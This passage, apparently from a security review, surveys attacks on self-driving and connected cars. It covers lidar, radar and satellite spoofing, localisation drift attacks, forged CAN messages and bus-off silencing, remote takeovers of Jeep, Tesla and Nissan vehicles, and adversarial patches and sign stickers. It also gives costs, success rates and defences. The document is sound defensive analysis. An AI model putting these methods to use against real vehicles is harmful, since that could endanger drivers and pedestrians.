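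Jin and colleagues then tested the removal attack on a moving car with a VLP-16 lidar, at speeds below 10 km/h. When the attacker followed the car closely, the detector missed the attacker's car in 87.2% of 500 frames. When the attacker waited at the roadside while the car turned, the detector missed it in 83.5% of 200 frames, at distances of up to 4 metres.

Aiming the antenna is much easier than aiming a laser. In a stationary test at one metre, the antenna hid a car even when pointed 35 degrees to the side of the lidar. But the range is short, at most 5.5 metres in any hiding test. An attacker could reach a taxi at a traffic light or follow one in slow traffic, but would have little time to affect a car passing at 60 km/h.

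The laboratory equipment cost about $52,000. A $168 set-up also removed points from the VLP-16 and shut it down, though it could not create false objects. But each lidar model is vulnerable at different frequencies, and an attacker has to find them first, preferably by testing an identical lidar with better equipment. Manufacturers can defend against this attack with shielding and filters, which add cost and complexity. The two lidars that shut down were older models, so newer ones may already handle serious faults better.

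### Making the car lose its place

Driverless cars also use lidar to work out where they are. In a process called scan matching, software shifts and rotates each new scan until it fits a stored map or the previous scans. The best fit gives the car's position.

How well this works depends on the surroundings. Beside a long, plain wall, a car can use lidar to measure its distance from the wall precisely, but it has little information about how far along the wall it is. A few lamp posts or corners may provide nearly all of that information, so an attacker who removes them can make the position estimate drift along the wall. The software builds a matrix *H* by adding up how strongly each lidar point constrains the estimate in each direction. The estimate is least certain in the direction with the smallest eigenvalue of *H*, and an attacker can look for the points that matter most in that direction.

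Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *SLAMSpoof* to choose where to place a laser beside a known route. In simulation, the removal attack caused an average error of about 14 metres from the chosen locations, compared with 1.1 metres from random ones. An attacker could realistically know a bus's route, but a taxi's route is harder to predict.

They then attacked a small ground robot outdoors from up to 50 metres away. Removing lidar points produced position errors of 4.2, 6.1 and 8.4 metres in three localisation programs. Adding false points produced errors of 2.8 to 4.8 metres, so the paper's headline figure of at least 4.2 metres for all three programs holds only for removal. Even the smallest of these errors is serious, since a deviation of 0.29 metres can be enough to touch the lane line on a local road. However, the robot used only lidar, with no inertial sensors or satellite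 positioning to check its readings against.

The original attack worked best in open areas with few landmarks. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) extended it to places with many landmarks. They injected a false wall or corner that moved steadily towards or away from the lidar, slowly enough that the software kept matching it from scan to scan. Each match added a small error in the same direction. In simulation, the moving shape caused an error of at least 3 metres in 87.2% of trials, compared with 22.8% for a false wall that stayed still.

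In a real indoor test, the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time against all three programs. The researchers calculated this rate by processing their recorded sensor data 100 times with different random starting conditions, not by carrying out 100 separate attacks. Two of the three programs already combined lidar with an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation, so adding such a sensor is not enough to prevent the attack if the software still relies on the lidar.

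The proposed defence uses the inertial data as an independent check on the lidar. It computes *D = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂*, where *E₁* and *E₂* are the differences between the two sensors' estimates of the car's direction and speed, and the *w* terms are weights. When *D* exceeds a threshold, the car stops using the lidar's position estimate and navigates by inertial data until the attack ends. In simulation, 96% of the alarms were correct and the system caught 97% of the errors caused by spoofing. The defence is promising because many vehicles already have the necessary sensors. But inertial navigation drifts, so it can cover only a short attack, and Nagata and colleagues found it difficult to set the weights for an unfamiliar route. The attack itself needs a predictable scan and may not work well on newer lidars.

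### Radar and ultrasonic sensors

Most car radars transmit a radio wave whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the radar is transmitting at a higher frequency than the echo's, and the gap is larger for more distant objects. If the frequency rises at a rate *S* and the gap is *f*, the delay is *f/S* and the distance is *R = cf/2S*, where *c* is the speed of light. An attacker who transmits a wave that rises at the same rate but produces a different gap can make an object appear at a false distance. An attacker can also hide real objects by transmitting strong noise.

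In their 2016 Tesla tests, Yan, Xu and Liu used laboratory radio equipment worth tens of thousands of dollars. Their interference made a detected object vanish from the car's display, but the car was standing still. In *Who Is in Control?* (2021), Sun, Balakrishnan and colleagues created false obstacles and shifted the apparent positions of real ones in field experiments with a self-driving Lincoln MKZ. The main countermeasure, similar to timing randomisation in lidar, is for the radar to vary its signal unpredictably and reject echoes that do not match.

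Ultrasonic sensors measure distance with sound and reach only a few metres. Yan, Xu and Liu jammed them with parts costing tens of dollars, so that the car no longer detected an obstacle. This is one of the cheapest attacks on any car sensor, but cars use these sensors mainly for parking, so a collision would usually happen at low speed.

### Satellite positioning

A satellite receiver times signals from several satellites to calculate its distance from each, then uses those distances to work out its position. The signals travel only one way, so a timing error of one microsecond changes the calculated distance by 300 metres, the full distance light travels in that time. The real signals are extremely weak when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out with imitations (spoofing) or noise (jamming).

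An attacker can spoof satellite positioning with a programmable radio that costs a few hundred dollars. In 2019 the company Regulus Cyber spoofed the position of a Tesla Model 3 that was following a route with its driver-assistance system on. The car slowed down and turned off the main road well before its planned exit. The test is good evidence of how the car reacted, but Regulus sells protection against such attacks and put the transmitting antenna on the car's roof, so it is weak evidence that an attacker could do the same from a distance.

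The main countermeasure is to compare the satellite position with wheel speed, inertial data and a lidar or camera map. A sudden jump of 300 metres is easy to reject, so an attacker has to shift the position gradually. Europe's Galileo system has also offered authenticated navigation data to civilian users since 2025, which lets compatible receivers reject fake data. However, an attacker may still be able to record and rebroadcast genuine signals.

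### Cost, skill and aim

| Attack | Equipment | Skill and preparation | Aiming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser against lidar | About $2,300 in parts, plus laboratory equipment | High: optics, fast electronics and tracking | Very difficult at long range, but automated in tests at 60 km/h |
| Radio interference against lidar | $168 to about $52,000 | High at first, to find a vulnerable frequency; lower afterwards | Easy, but only within a few metres |
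| Radar spoofing | Specialised radio equipment | High: the false wave has to match the radar's | Moderate, because radio beams are wider than laser beams |
| Ultrasonic jamming | Tens of dollars | Low | Easy, but only at close range |
| Satellite spoofing | A few hundred dollars | Moderate for a crude false position, high for a gradual one | Little, because the signal spreads over an area |

Satellite spoofing is the easiest of these attacks to start from a distance, but a driverless car that locates itself mainly by lidar can often do without satellite positioning for a while. Laser attacks require the most preparation and are the best-documented way to hide a pedestrian from a fast-moving car's sensor. All of these attacks except ultrasonic jamming require considerably more technical knowledge than putting a sticker on a sign. However, much of the work only has to be done once, because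 someone who has built a tracking laser or found a lidar's vulnerable frequency can use it again on every car with the same sensor.

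## What does it take to command a car's steering and brakes?

To apply the brakes or turn the wheels directly, an attacker has to break into the car's computers, and usually has to get through several in a row. Attacking the sensors with a heat lamp or a laser doesn't require access to those computers.

### From the touchscreen to the brakes

*Monitoring Vulnerabilities in Next-Generation Automotive Operating Systems* (2026) describes the usual route. The attacker takes over the infotainment unit (the computer behind the central touchscreen), passes through a vulnerable gateway to the car's internal network, and sends forged messages to the brake or steering ECU. An outsider therefore needs a way in, code running on a connected computer, a way past the gateway, and messages that the target ECU will accept. In principle, a manufacturer can stop the attack by blocking any one of these.

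Serag and colleagues list many ways into a car besides its cellular, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth units: keyless entry, tyre-pressure sensors, the radio, phone apps and the wireless dongles that some owners plug into the diagnostic port. The infotainment unit is the most exposed computer, and *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (2026) attributes 70% of the in-vehicle flaws it catalogued to infotainment. An attacker who can touch the car has shorter routes, such as the diagnostic port or the wiring behind a bumper or headlight, and can skip every step but the last by connecting a device to the right wire.

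To run code on one of the car's computers, an attacker can either replace its software or exploit a bug in it. Code signing makes replacement difficult because the computer installs only updates with a cryptographic signature that the manufacturer alone can produce. It does not stop an attacker from exploiting a bug in software the manufacturer has signed.

Manufacturers also split functions between chips inside a unit. Zero Day Initiative's *Multiple Vulnerabilities in the Mazda In-Vehicle Infotainment (IVI) System* (2024) describes a typical design, in which one chip runs Linux and the apps that the driver sees, while a simpler microcontroller handles CAN communication. An attacker who takes over the apps still has to take over the microcontroller or find a message that it will forward.

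The gateway, which filters messages between the car's networks, is a second barrier of the same kind. But it can't block everything from the infotainment unit, because some of that unit's messages to other ECUs are legitimate, and flaws in the gateway's rules or software weaken its protection.

Finally, the steering or brake ECU can refuse a command that makes no sense. A steering ECU might accept commands from the parking assistant only at walking pace, or limit the torque so that the driver can overpower the motor. These limits can work even after an attacker has compromised every other computer, provided the ECU enforces them itself and does not rely on a speed reading that the attacker can forge. They probably protect a driverless car less than a Level 2 car. A driverless car has to brake hard and swerve in an emergency, so its ECUs have to accept commands that would be dangerous at the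 wrong moment.

### Why a forged CAN message works

A classic CAN message consists mainly of an identifier and up to 8 bytes of data. *Cyberattacks and Countermeasures for In-Vehicle Networks* (Aliwa, Perera and colleagues, 2020) explains that the identifier indicates what the message contains and how urgent it is, but that the message has no sender address. If two ECUs start transmitting at the same time, the message with the lower identifier goes first. Normally only one ECU uses each identifier, so the others infer the sender from the identifier, although any ECU on the network could have used it.

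An attacker still has to know what the bytes mean. Manufacturers usually keep their message formats secret, but Serag and colleagues found that attackers can learn enough by recording traffic and watching which values change as the car does different things. Researchers have also published the formats for many models. Decoding an unfamiliar car's messages is a lot of work, but the attacker only has to do it once per model.

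A harder problem is that the real ECU keeps transmitting. If a forged message requests full braking and a genuine one requests no braking a few milliseconds later, the brakes may hardly respond, or the brake ECU may detect the conflict and reject both. Attackers therefore often try to silence the real ECU first.

An attacker can use CAN's fault handling to disconnect a healthy ECU from the network. Each ECU keeps a counter that rises by 8 whenever one of its transmissions fails, and it disconnects itself when the counter exceeds 255. This rule stops a broken ECU from disrupting the others, but an attacker can trigger it by making 32 of a healthy ECU's transmissions fail in a row, which adds 256 to the counter.

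Serag and colleagues reviewed 150 papers on CAN attacks and defences and judged how readily each type of attack would work on other vehicles. They call an attack highly replicable if it exploits the CAN standard itself, is at most moderately difficult, and does not require physical access. Six of the ten types that falsify or manipulate messages met this definition, as did four of the seven that disrupt communication. These ratings are strong evidence that attacks are easy once the attacker controls a computer on the network, but they don't address how hard it is to gain that control.

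### What authentication can and cannot prevent

The obvious remedy is to authenticate each message. The sender uses a secret key to compute a short code from the message, and the receiver uses the same key to check it. The message also needs a counter or something similar, so that an attacker can't record a genuine brake command and send it again later.

The code is hard to fit in an 8-byte message. Many messages already use all 8 bytes, and splitting them in two adds traffic to a network that carries at most one megabit per second. Even a short code, though, is quite effective against guessing. Suppose a manufacturer uses three bytes for the code and one for the counter, leaving four for data. A three-byte code has 2²⁴ possible values, about 16.8 million, so an attacker who guesses 100 times a second would need about 47 hours on average to get one forged message accepted. An ECU that counts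 failed attempts would detect the attack long before then.

Some designs send the code in a later message instead. A brake ECU must then either wait for the code or act on an unchecked command. Other designs use a central monitor, which checks messages for all the ECUs and destroys forged ones before the receivers accept them. This spares small ECUs much of the computation, although they still have to add codes to the messages they send.

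Authentication does not stop an attacker who has taken over an ECU that holds the right key. The computer that plans a self-driving car's route and manoeuvres is allowed to command the steering, so an attacker who controls it can send false commands with valid codes. Authentication also does little to stop attackers from blocking genuine messages, so a manufacturer could make brake commands very hard to forge but still easy to block. Of the defence papers that Serag and colleagues reviewed, 88 mainly protect the integrity of messages and only 5 mainly protect their availability, and attacks on availability have the largest share of easily repeated methods with no effective defence.

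### From a laptop in the car to a Jeep on the motorway

Koscher, Czeskis and colleagues gave the first thorough demonstration in 2010. They connected a laptop to the diagnostic port of an ordinary saloon car and found they could stop the engine, apply the brakes, or prevent the driver from braking. They tested some of these attacks on a closed runway. Critics pointed out that someone with access to the inside of a car could simply cut the brake lines.

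In 2011, Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues, from the same group, greatly weakened this objection about physical access by breaking into a car without touching the diagnostic port. They got in through a mechanic's diagnostic tool, a music file on a CD, Bluetooth, and the car's cellular connection. Each route let them send messages to the car's other systems, but finding these routes took a team of specialists a great deal of reverse engineering.

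In 2015, Miller and Valasek attacked a Jeep Cherokee over the internet while a journalist was driving it on a motorway. They entered the infotainment unit through its cellular connection. That unit could not send CAN messages of their choice, but the neighbouring chip could. They were able to replace that chip's software because it did not check for a signature. They then cut the transmission, and the Jeep lost speed in traffic. In a car park, they also disabled the brakes.

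Their control of the steering was far more limited, working only at low speed in reverse because the commands came through the parking assistant. Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles, and the mobile network blocked the connection that the researchers had used. The flaw affected more cars than a roadside laser could, but finding it took the two researchers months, and the manufacturer and the network could close it.

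In 2016, Miller and Valasek found a way to turn the Jeep's steering wheel at higher speeds. They first disabled the legitimate ECU so that it could no longer send conflicting messages. Their result suggests that limits built into the steering system may not stop an attacker who understands how the ECUs check one another. It doesn't show that anyone could do this remotely, because they used a laptop plugged into the car, and the remote entry route from 2015 had been closed by then.

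### What Tencent reached in Tesla's cars

In 2016, Keen Security Lab, a research group at the Chinese company Tencent, applied the brakes of a moving Tesla Model S from 19 kilometres away. The attack started in the car's web browser, after the car connected to a Wi-Fi hotspot that the researchers controlled. Tesla fixed the flaws within about ten days and began requiring signatures on gateway software.

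The researchers got past the signatures the following year. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *How we Remotely Compromised the Gateway, BCM, and Autopilot ECUs* (2018) describes how they again entered through the browser and took full control of the central display. The gateway now checked signatures before accepting an update, but two pieces of its software treated file names differently, so the researchers could put an unsigned file where the gateway would run it on restarting. They used their access to alter the light and door show hidden in the Model X, which is harmless but requires control of several body ECUs.

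They also reached the Autopilot computer from the central display, through a flaw that existed for less than a month. Tesla fixed the gateway flaw within days of learning about it. A flaw that a manufacturer can patch remotely in a few days is much less useful to an attacker than one that needs a recall, at least once the manufacturer knows about it.

Access to the driving computer matters most for self-driving cars. In 2019, Keen Security Lab reported that its researchers had taken over a Tesla's Autopilot computer and could then steer the car with a wireless gamepad, even when the driver had not switched Autopilot on. The Autopilot computer was already allowed to steer, so the attackers did not need to make the steering ECU accept commands from an unusual source. Tesla had fixed the main flaw before the report came out.

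Security researchers continue to find ways onto Tesla's internal network. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Tesla Model 3 VCSEC Integer Overflow Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) credits three researchers from the French company Synacktiv with finding a flaw in how the Model 3 handled data from its tyre-pressure sensors. An attacker within radio range could run code without logging in and send arbitrary CAN messages. This is a short route to CAN, but to steer the car, the attacker would also need to get past the other ECUs' checks. Tesla fixed the flaw in a 2024 update.

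### A Nissan Leaf's steering wheel, over the internet

The best recent evidence that attackers can steer a car remotely comes from PCAutomotive, a security company in Budapest. In *Remote Exploitation of Nissan Leaf*, Evdokimov and Motspan (2025) describe how their team attacked a 2020 model. They first practised on a test bench built from an infotainment unit, a gateway and other parts bought on eBay or found in a scrapyard.

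The researchers got in through a flaw in the infotainment unit's Bluetooth software. The car accepted new Bluetooth devices only while a particular menu was open on the touchscreen, so an attacker needed the driver's unwitting help, but pairing then required no confirmation. The flaw gave the researchers full control of the unit's main chip, which let them make their access permanent and communicate with the car through its own internet connection. An attacker would therefore have to be near the car only once.

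As in the Jeep, a separate chip handled CAN. The researchers found a legitimate way to send messages through this chip, but it accepted only certain identifiers. They considered replacing the chip's software, but it checked signatures. They then found a bug in how it processed requests from the main chip. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32058* (2026), the entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, confirms that this bug let an attacker send arbitrary CAN messages and rates its severity 9.3 out of 10.

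The gateway was the last obstacle before the steering. TechSpot's *Hackers show how they can fully control your 2020 Nissan Leaf remotely* reproduces PCAutomotive's list of flaws, which includes "improper traffic filtration between CAN buses", so the gateway let through messages it should have blocked. The separation of chips, the signatures and the list of permitted identifiers had all slowed the researchers down, but they could get around each one.

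For the demonstration, one researcher used a laptop to control the Leaf remotely while two others rode in it. Glon (2025) reports in *Hackers Manage To Take Control of Nissan Leaf’s Steering Remotely* that the researcher at the laptop tracked the car, recorded the passengers' conversation, sounded the horn and yanked the steering wheel, and could do so while the car was moving. Glon gives neither the car's speed nor how far the wheel turned. Both matter, because a sharp turn at 10 km/h in a car park is much less dangerous than a small one at 100 km/h.

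Centro's *Hackers Figure Out How To Remote Control Nissan Leaf Over The Internet* (2025) reports that the researchers could not operate the accelerator or the brakes, although TechSpot's headline claims full control. TechSpot also considers the attack less serious because an attacker who cannot see the road has little practical use for the controls. An attacker would need to see the road to drive the car somewhere, but not to cause a crash.

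PCAutomotive began reporting the flaws in August 2023, and Nissan confirmed them in January 2024, according to SecurityWeek. Nissan declined to describe its countermeasures. The attack affected one model from one period and took a skilled team a long time to develop. But it shows that a team without the resources of a state could still remotely steer a production car from five model years after the Jeep recall.

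### The wires behind the BYD demonstration

A more publicised demonstration, in September 2026, is weaker evidence. The Australian television programme *Four Corners* showed the security researcher Dan Hreszczuk interfering with a BYD Shark 6 pickup while a journalist drove it. Carscoops' *A Hacker Took Control Of A BYD For TV* describes how he locked the driver in, played loud music, listened through the microphones, and operated the wipers and lights while the pickup was moving.

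BYD replied that Hreszczuk had tapped into the car's wiring to control the wipers and headlights. According to Carscoops' *BYD Says ‘Hacker’ Tapped Into Shark 6 Wiring*, BYD also claimed that an app cannot use the microphone or location data until the driver accepts an on-screen prompt. BYD promised an update to close the route into the infotainment unit and said it had tightened access through the diagnostic port.

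The facts are less disputed than the headlines suggest. Fortify Labs, Hreszczuk's company, confirms in *BYD Shark 6* (2026) that it connected a small computer to the CAN wiring to imitate an ECU that an attacker had already compromised. It also needed physical access to install its software on the infotainment unit, which it could then control remotely. The company says it was not trying to break in, because the programme had asked it to simulate the access that a manufacturer has to its own cars.

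The demonstration's infotainment experiment is evidence that someone with brief access to a car can later spy on its occupants from far away. The experiment with the lights and wipers shows what a compromised ECU could do, but not that a remote attacker could compromise one. Neither experiment involved the steering or the brakes. Fortify Labs also credits BYD with keeping its software away from more sensitive components, including the cameras, although Fortify Labs did not try to gain deeper access.

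The company's point about manufacturers deserves more attention than the tapped wire. A manufacturer can send commands and software updates to its cars remotely. An attacker who took over that system, including the ability to sign updates, could get past most of the barriers that stopped or delayed everyone else, and would reach a whole fleet at once. Fortify Labs did not test BYD's servers, so its work doesn't show how hard this would be.

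### Why unlocking a car is easier than steering it

Most remote attacks on cars go no further than unlocking, starting or tracking them. *Controlling vehicle features of Nissan LEAFs across the globe via vulnerable APIs* (Hunt, 2016) described how strangers could operate some of a Leaf's features through the web service behind its phone app. In 2024, Curry and colleagues found that they could locate, unlock and start many Kias if they knew a car's number plate.

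Unlocking or tracking a car remotely takes far fewer steps. Manufacturers offer these features deliberately, so the car is designed to carry out such requests when they come from the company's servers. An attacker who finds a flaw in the website or account system can make the request in the owner's name, without running any code in the car or getting past its gateway. Apps do not normally let owners steer a car at 60 km/h. Features that let an owner move a parked car by phone are a partial exception, but they usually work only at very low speed.

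Not every "remote hack" is therefore evidence that attackers can control how a car drives. Of the remote attacks described here, those on the Jeep, the Model S and the Leaf affected the driving of a moving car. The Leaf attack is the only one of these in which researchers outside the car turned its steering wheel while it was moving forwards.

*Hacking infotainment systems in BYD and Lynk&Co cars* (Laskov, 2026) describes a newer, intermediate result. In November 2026, Xu, Meng and colleagues reported that they could manipulate driver-assistance functions in three Chinese car models by hacking only the infotainment system. Laskov does not mention any takeover of the steering. But if infotainment software can change how driver assistance behaves, an attacker may not need to forge commands to the steering ECU.

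### CAN XL keeps the old weaknesses

Replacing CAN will not solve these problems by itself, even though the latest version, CAN XL, has added security features and plenty of room for an authentication code. A CAN XL message can carry up to 2,048 bytes, so a 16-byte code would take up less than 1% of the longest message.

Georgia Tech's *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in Next-Generation Vehicle Technology* (2026) describes seven new flaws in the CAN XL standard that could let an attacker intercept and replace messages, send different information to different ECUs, or take an ECU offline. The researchers confirmed all seven on commercial CAN XL hardware and demonstrated attacks on a test network. They also found that the basic rules for sending messages and handling errors still have every known weakness of the older versions. Several attacks were faster and harder to detect than their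 equivalents on classic CAN.

All of these attacks first require control of a computer on the car's internal network. CAN XL does not give an outsider a new way into the car, so the findings do not apply to the hardest part of a remote attack. But they do mean that manufacturers should not expect a newer network to contain an attacker who gets in.

Few production vehicles use CAN XL yet, but Saman Zonouz, one of the researchers, expects it to become the main network for driver-assistance systems in future cars. The researchers have proposed changes to the CAN XL standard that would prevent several of the attacks, and one hardware manufacturer has fixed a bug they reported. Zonouz argues that changing the standard now is far easier than changing it after manufacturers have built it into millions of cars.

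### The same foothold can deceive the camera

An attacker who has reached the internal network can falsify sensor readings instead of sending commands. Peri and Wool's camera attack does this from an ECU on the same Ethernet network as the camera. Their software could insert a false sign or light by replacing a whole frame, a horizontal stripe covering less than 10% of the image, or just a small patch. Peri and Wool consider this easier than attacking CAN, partly because manufacturers protect CAN better. Whether it is easier in practice depends on the car. Their Kia had an added camera and a computer with experimental software, while many production cars connect their cameras through dedicated cables instead of a shared network.

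They also doubt that other sensors would expose the deception. Driver-assistance systems often brake when a single sensor reports a hazard with high confidence, since ignoring a real hazard could be fatal. This argument works for a false stop sign, but not for an attacker who wants the car to ignore a pedestrian, because the lidar or radar may still detect the person.

Software that looked for irregularities in the video caught clumsy attacks, but more careful ones evaded it easily. Peri and Wool had more success with a defence in which the driving computer asks the camera for a slightly different picture width in each frame. The pixels arrive row by row, so if an attacker inserts rows that are 4 pixels too long, each row starts 4 pixels further out of place than the one before. After 50 rows the error is 200 pixels, which slants a stop sign beyond recognition.

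Against this defence, the best attack kept a stop sign recognisable for 0.2 seconds, with a success probability of 0.2%, but the sign must stay recognisable for 2.5 seconds to stop the vehicle. However, Peri and Wool assumed that the attacker could not read the computer's instructions to the camera. An attacker who could read them would know the right width, so authenticating the video would be safer where the hardware allows it.

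A foothold also removes most of the difficulties of deceiving a sensor from outside. The attacker does not need to aim at a moving lens, wait for darkness, or print a pattern that works from every angle. They can also keep up the deception for as long as they have access. In Peri and Wool's car, one Ethernet switch connected the cameras, radars and lidar to the computer. An attacker in that position might be able to falsify the data from all of them consistently, which would be extremely hard from the roadside.

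## Does a deceived sensor make the car drive dangerously?

Many tests of sensor attacks examine only the software that interprets the sensor data. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) added patches to the vehicle ahead in recorded driving video. At distances under 20 metres, the strongest patches made openpilot's perception model misjudge the distance to that vehicle by 34 metres on average. But the recording stays the same whatever the software decides, so only a closed-loop test could show whether openpilot would have hit the vehicle.

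Attacks that fool a detector can still fail to make the car drive dangerously in closed-loop tests. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested the main published attacks that hide stop signs from a detector on a complete driving system. The best attack made the detector miss the sign more than 70% of the time on average, but none of the attacks made the car run a stop sign at normal speeds for roads with stop signs. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites this result as a main reason for testing attacks in a closed loop on real hardware.

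### Following a ghost vehicle to the brakes

Zhang and colleagues reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and worked out how each type of error would travel through a vehicle's software. They drew the attacks as graphs, in which the first node might be a laser aimed at a lidar, the next a false object in the detector's output, and the last a collision. Each link has a condition that the error must meet, or the attack fails. The conditions mostly concern how precise the error is, how long it lasts and how far it is from the car.

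Experts drew these graphs by hand from published papers. Fifteen researchers in the field reviewed a sample, and at least 90% rated them correct or largely correct on every measure of accuracy. The reviewers were much less satisfied with how the graphs represent uncertainty. The graphs are therefore a good guide to where an attack might fail, but not to how often it will fail.

Suppose an attacker uses a laser to make a lidar report a ghost vehicle ahead. The attack must first get past sensor fusion, because the camera still shows an empty road. If the software brakes whenever either sensor detects an obstacle, the ghost makes the car brake, but an attacker who wants to hide a real car has to deceive both sensors. If the software brakes only when both sensors detect an obstacle, the ghost fails, and hiding a real car takes deceiving only one of them. Real fusion software is more sophisticated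 than either rule, but it faces the same trade-off.

Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation that Zhang and colleagues examined, only 4 had been tested against sensor fusion, in which the car combines data from several sensors. The other 55 might still work on such a car, but we can't infer much about that from their published success rates.

The attack must then get past the tracking software, which tolerates brief errors because detectors make mistakes even when nobody is attacking them. This makes hiding an object particularly difficult. If an attack hides a pedestrian in 90% of frames, and each frame is independent, the chance of hiding the pedestrian for one second at 20 frames per second is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. In practice, errors tend to come in runs, which helps the attacker, but a tracker that has already picked up the pedestrian will also keep tracking them through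 a few missed frames.

The same tolerance can help an attacker create a ghost vehicle. Once the tracker has accepted the ghost, it fills in the frames where the attack fails, so intermittent false detections can become a continuous track.

Prediction software then estimates where the ghost will go. This can turn a distant error into an apparent collision course, as in the survey's example of a medium-range ghost. The error has to stay consistent, however, and one study in the survey found it much harder to mislead prediction software for six frames than for one.

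The answer also depends on details that simplified test systems leave out. Researchers have attacked a neural network that Baidu's Apollo uses only for nearby objects on roads without clear lane markings. Otherwise, Apollo bases its predictions mainly on the lanes. It also smooths each object's path and may make no prediction for an object that is barely moving. In one published attack, objects placed around a parked car made prediction software expect the car to move. Zhang and colleagues point out that Apollo would not have made any prediction for a parked car.

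Finally, the ghost has to change how the planning software drives the car. A ghost vehicle close by and directly ahead calls for hard braking, but one in another lane may have no effect. Other errors are dangerous only in particular situations. Missing a stop sign causes a crash only if something is crossing the junction at the time, and a car whose map includes the sign may stop anyway.

Small errors can also grow as they pass through the software. Using recorded driving data, Zhang and colleagues switched a detector's label for a nearby vehicle from "car" to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker treated the motorcycle as a new object and deleted the car, along with the history needed to predict its movement. In another experiment, they delayed the lidar data by one second, and a widely used fusion model missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead. An attacker might do more damage by disrupting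 the links between components than by completely fooling one component, although neither experiment tested how a car would respond.

### Why false stops are easier than false turns

*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on complete driving programs, or agents, from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition held in the CARLA simulator. The study used three agents, TCP, NEAT and Rails, without changing their code. All three perceive the road only through cameras. Rails outputs driving commands directly. NEAT predicts waypoints, a series of positions the car should pass through, and TCP predicts both waypoints and commands. A conventional feedback controller turns the waypoints into steering and acceleration.

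The attacker in this study knows everything about the agent's neural network but nothing about the controller or any other software around it. Wong and colleagues placed patches in the simulated street, where a car would drive up to them. They used one patch of 4 m² to try to make the car stop, and two patches of 6 m² to try to make it leave its lane or miss a turn.

The stopping attack worked on all three agents, bringing each car to a halt before it completed its route. The researchers repeated the test three times with TCP and got the same result. A patch of random noise had no effect on TCP, nor did one designed without allowing for variations in lighting. The researchers had turned off the simulator's lighting effects on the patches because the lighting bleached the colours, so a printed patch on a sunny road might be less effective.

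Steering was much harder to attack. The patches made the neural networks of TCP and NEAT predict paths in the wrong direction, but the cars stayed on course because both agents use satellite positioning to compare the predicted path with the next target point on the route. If the path points too far away from the target, the agent steers towards the target instead. The study reports no steering results for Rails.

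To check that the rule was responsible, Wong and colleagues replaced the network's prediction with a constant left turn, the strongest effect a patch could have. The cars still stayed in their lane. When the researchers turned off TCP's rule, the patches worked. The patches failed against NEAT even without its rule, probably because of how its controller converts waypoints into steering, but with the rule off, a constant false turn did push NEAT out of its lane.

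Whether the rule overrides a false turn depends partly on where the next target point is, so some places are safer than others. Wong and colleagues checked the routes in the Leaderboard's scenarios and found that TCP's rule alone made steering attacks impossible in at least 30% of locations in Town 2, the simulated town where they ran their tests. Elsewhere, an attack may be possible, but only if the patch misleads the network for long enough to move the car.

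The rule was probably written to correct ordinary mistakes, but it stopped an attack that had completely fooled the neural network. It did nothing against the stopping attacks because it checks the car's direction, not its speed. It also relies on the satellite position, which the attacker in this study could not change. Someone who could spoof that position as well might be able to make the rule misdirect the car.

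### Traffic signs and four commercial cars

Simulated agents are much simpler than the software in a production car. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving conditions. But success against one system doesn't show that other systems are vulnerable.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from best-selling brands in the United States. They reproduced three published attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE) that use stickers to hide signs from a detector. They assumed the attacker knows nothing about the car's software, so they designed the stickers using two publicly available detectors and hoped the stickers would also fool the cars.

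Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed-limit signs, which made 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detector. Only 2 of the 30 (6.7%) worked, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on unfamiliar detectors. Both defeated the same car's stop-sign recognition in all three attempts. FTE, which had the best published record, never worked. One popular car was therefore very vulnerable to a cheap sticker, but an attacker who picked a car and a sticker at random would usually fail.

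These tests took place on the roof of a car park at 5 mph, on sunny afternoons. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign to the driver, so the study did not measure whether any car drove differently. Three attempts per combination are also too few to detect an attack that works, say, one time in ten.

### When a car remembers a sign

Wang and colleagues found a possible reason for the low success rate. They showed each stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot where it had been. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds and deleted it only after passing its position. Ordinary tracking software typically keeps an object in memory for less than three seconds.

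This memory makes a real sign harder to hide and a false sign easier to create, because the car only has to recognise a sign once on the way. Suppose the car has *m* separate opportunities to recognise a sign as it approaches, and an attack succeeds at each one with probability *f*. The probability of hiding a real sign is *f^m*, because the attack has to succeed every time, while the probability of creating a false sign is *1 − (1 − f)^m*, because the attack has to succeed at least once.

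If *f* is 50% and the car has five opportunities to detect the sign, hiding a sign works about 3% of the time and creating one works about 97% of the time. A conventional test would score both attacks at 50%. The formula assumes that the opportunities are independent, which probably isn't quite true, but creating a sign would still work more often than hiding one.

Wang and colleagues then tested the three hiding attacks outdoors at distances of up to 30 metres, this time against detectors that the attacker knew completely. They used a version of the formula that lets *f* vary with distance to calculate how often each attack would succeed against a car that remembers signs.

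| Hiding attack | Average success, frame by frame | Estimated success if the car remembers signs |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP2 shows why the average is misleading. It hid the sign in every frame at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres, so a car driving towards the sign would almost certainly recognise it before reaching it.

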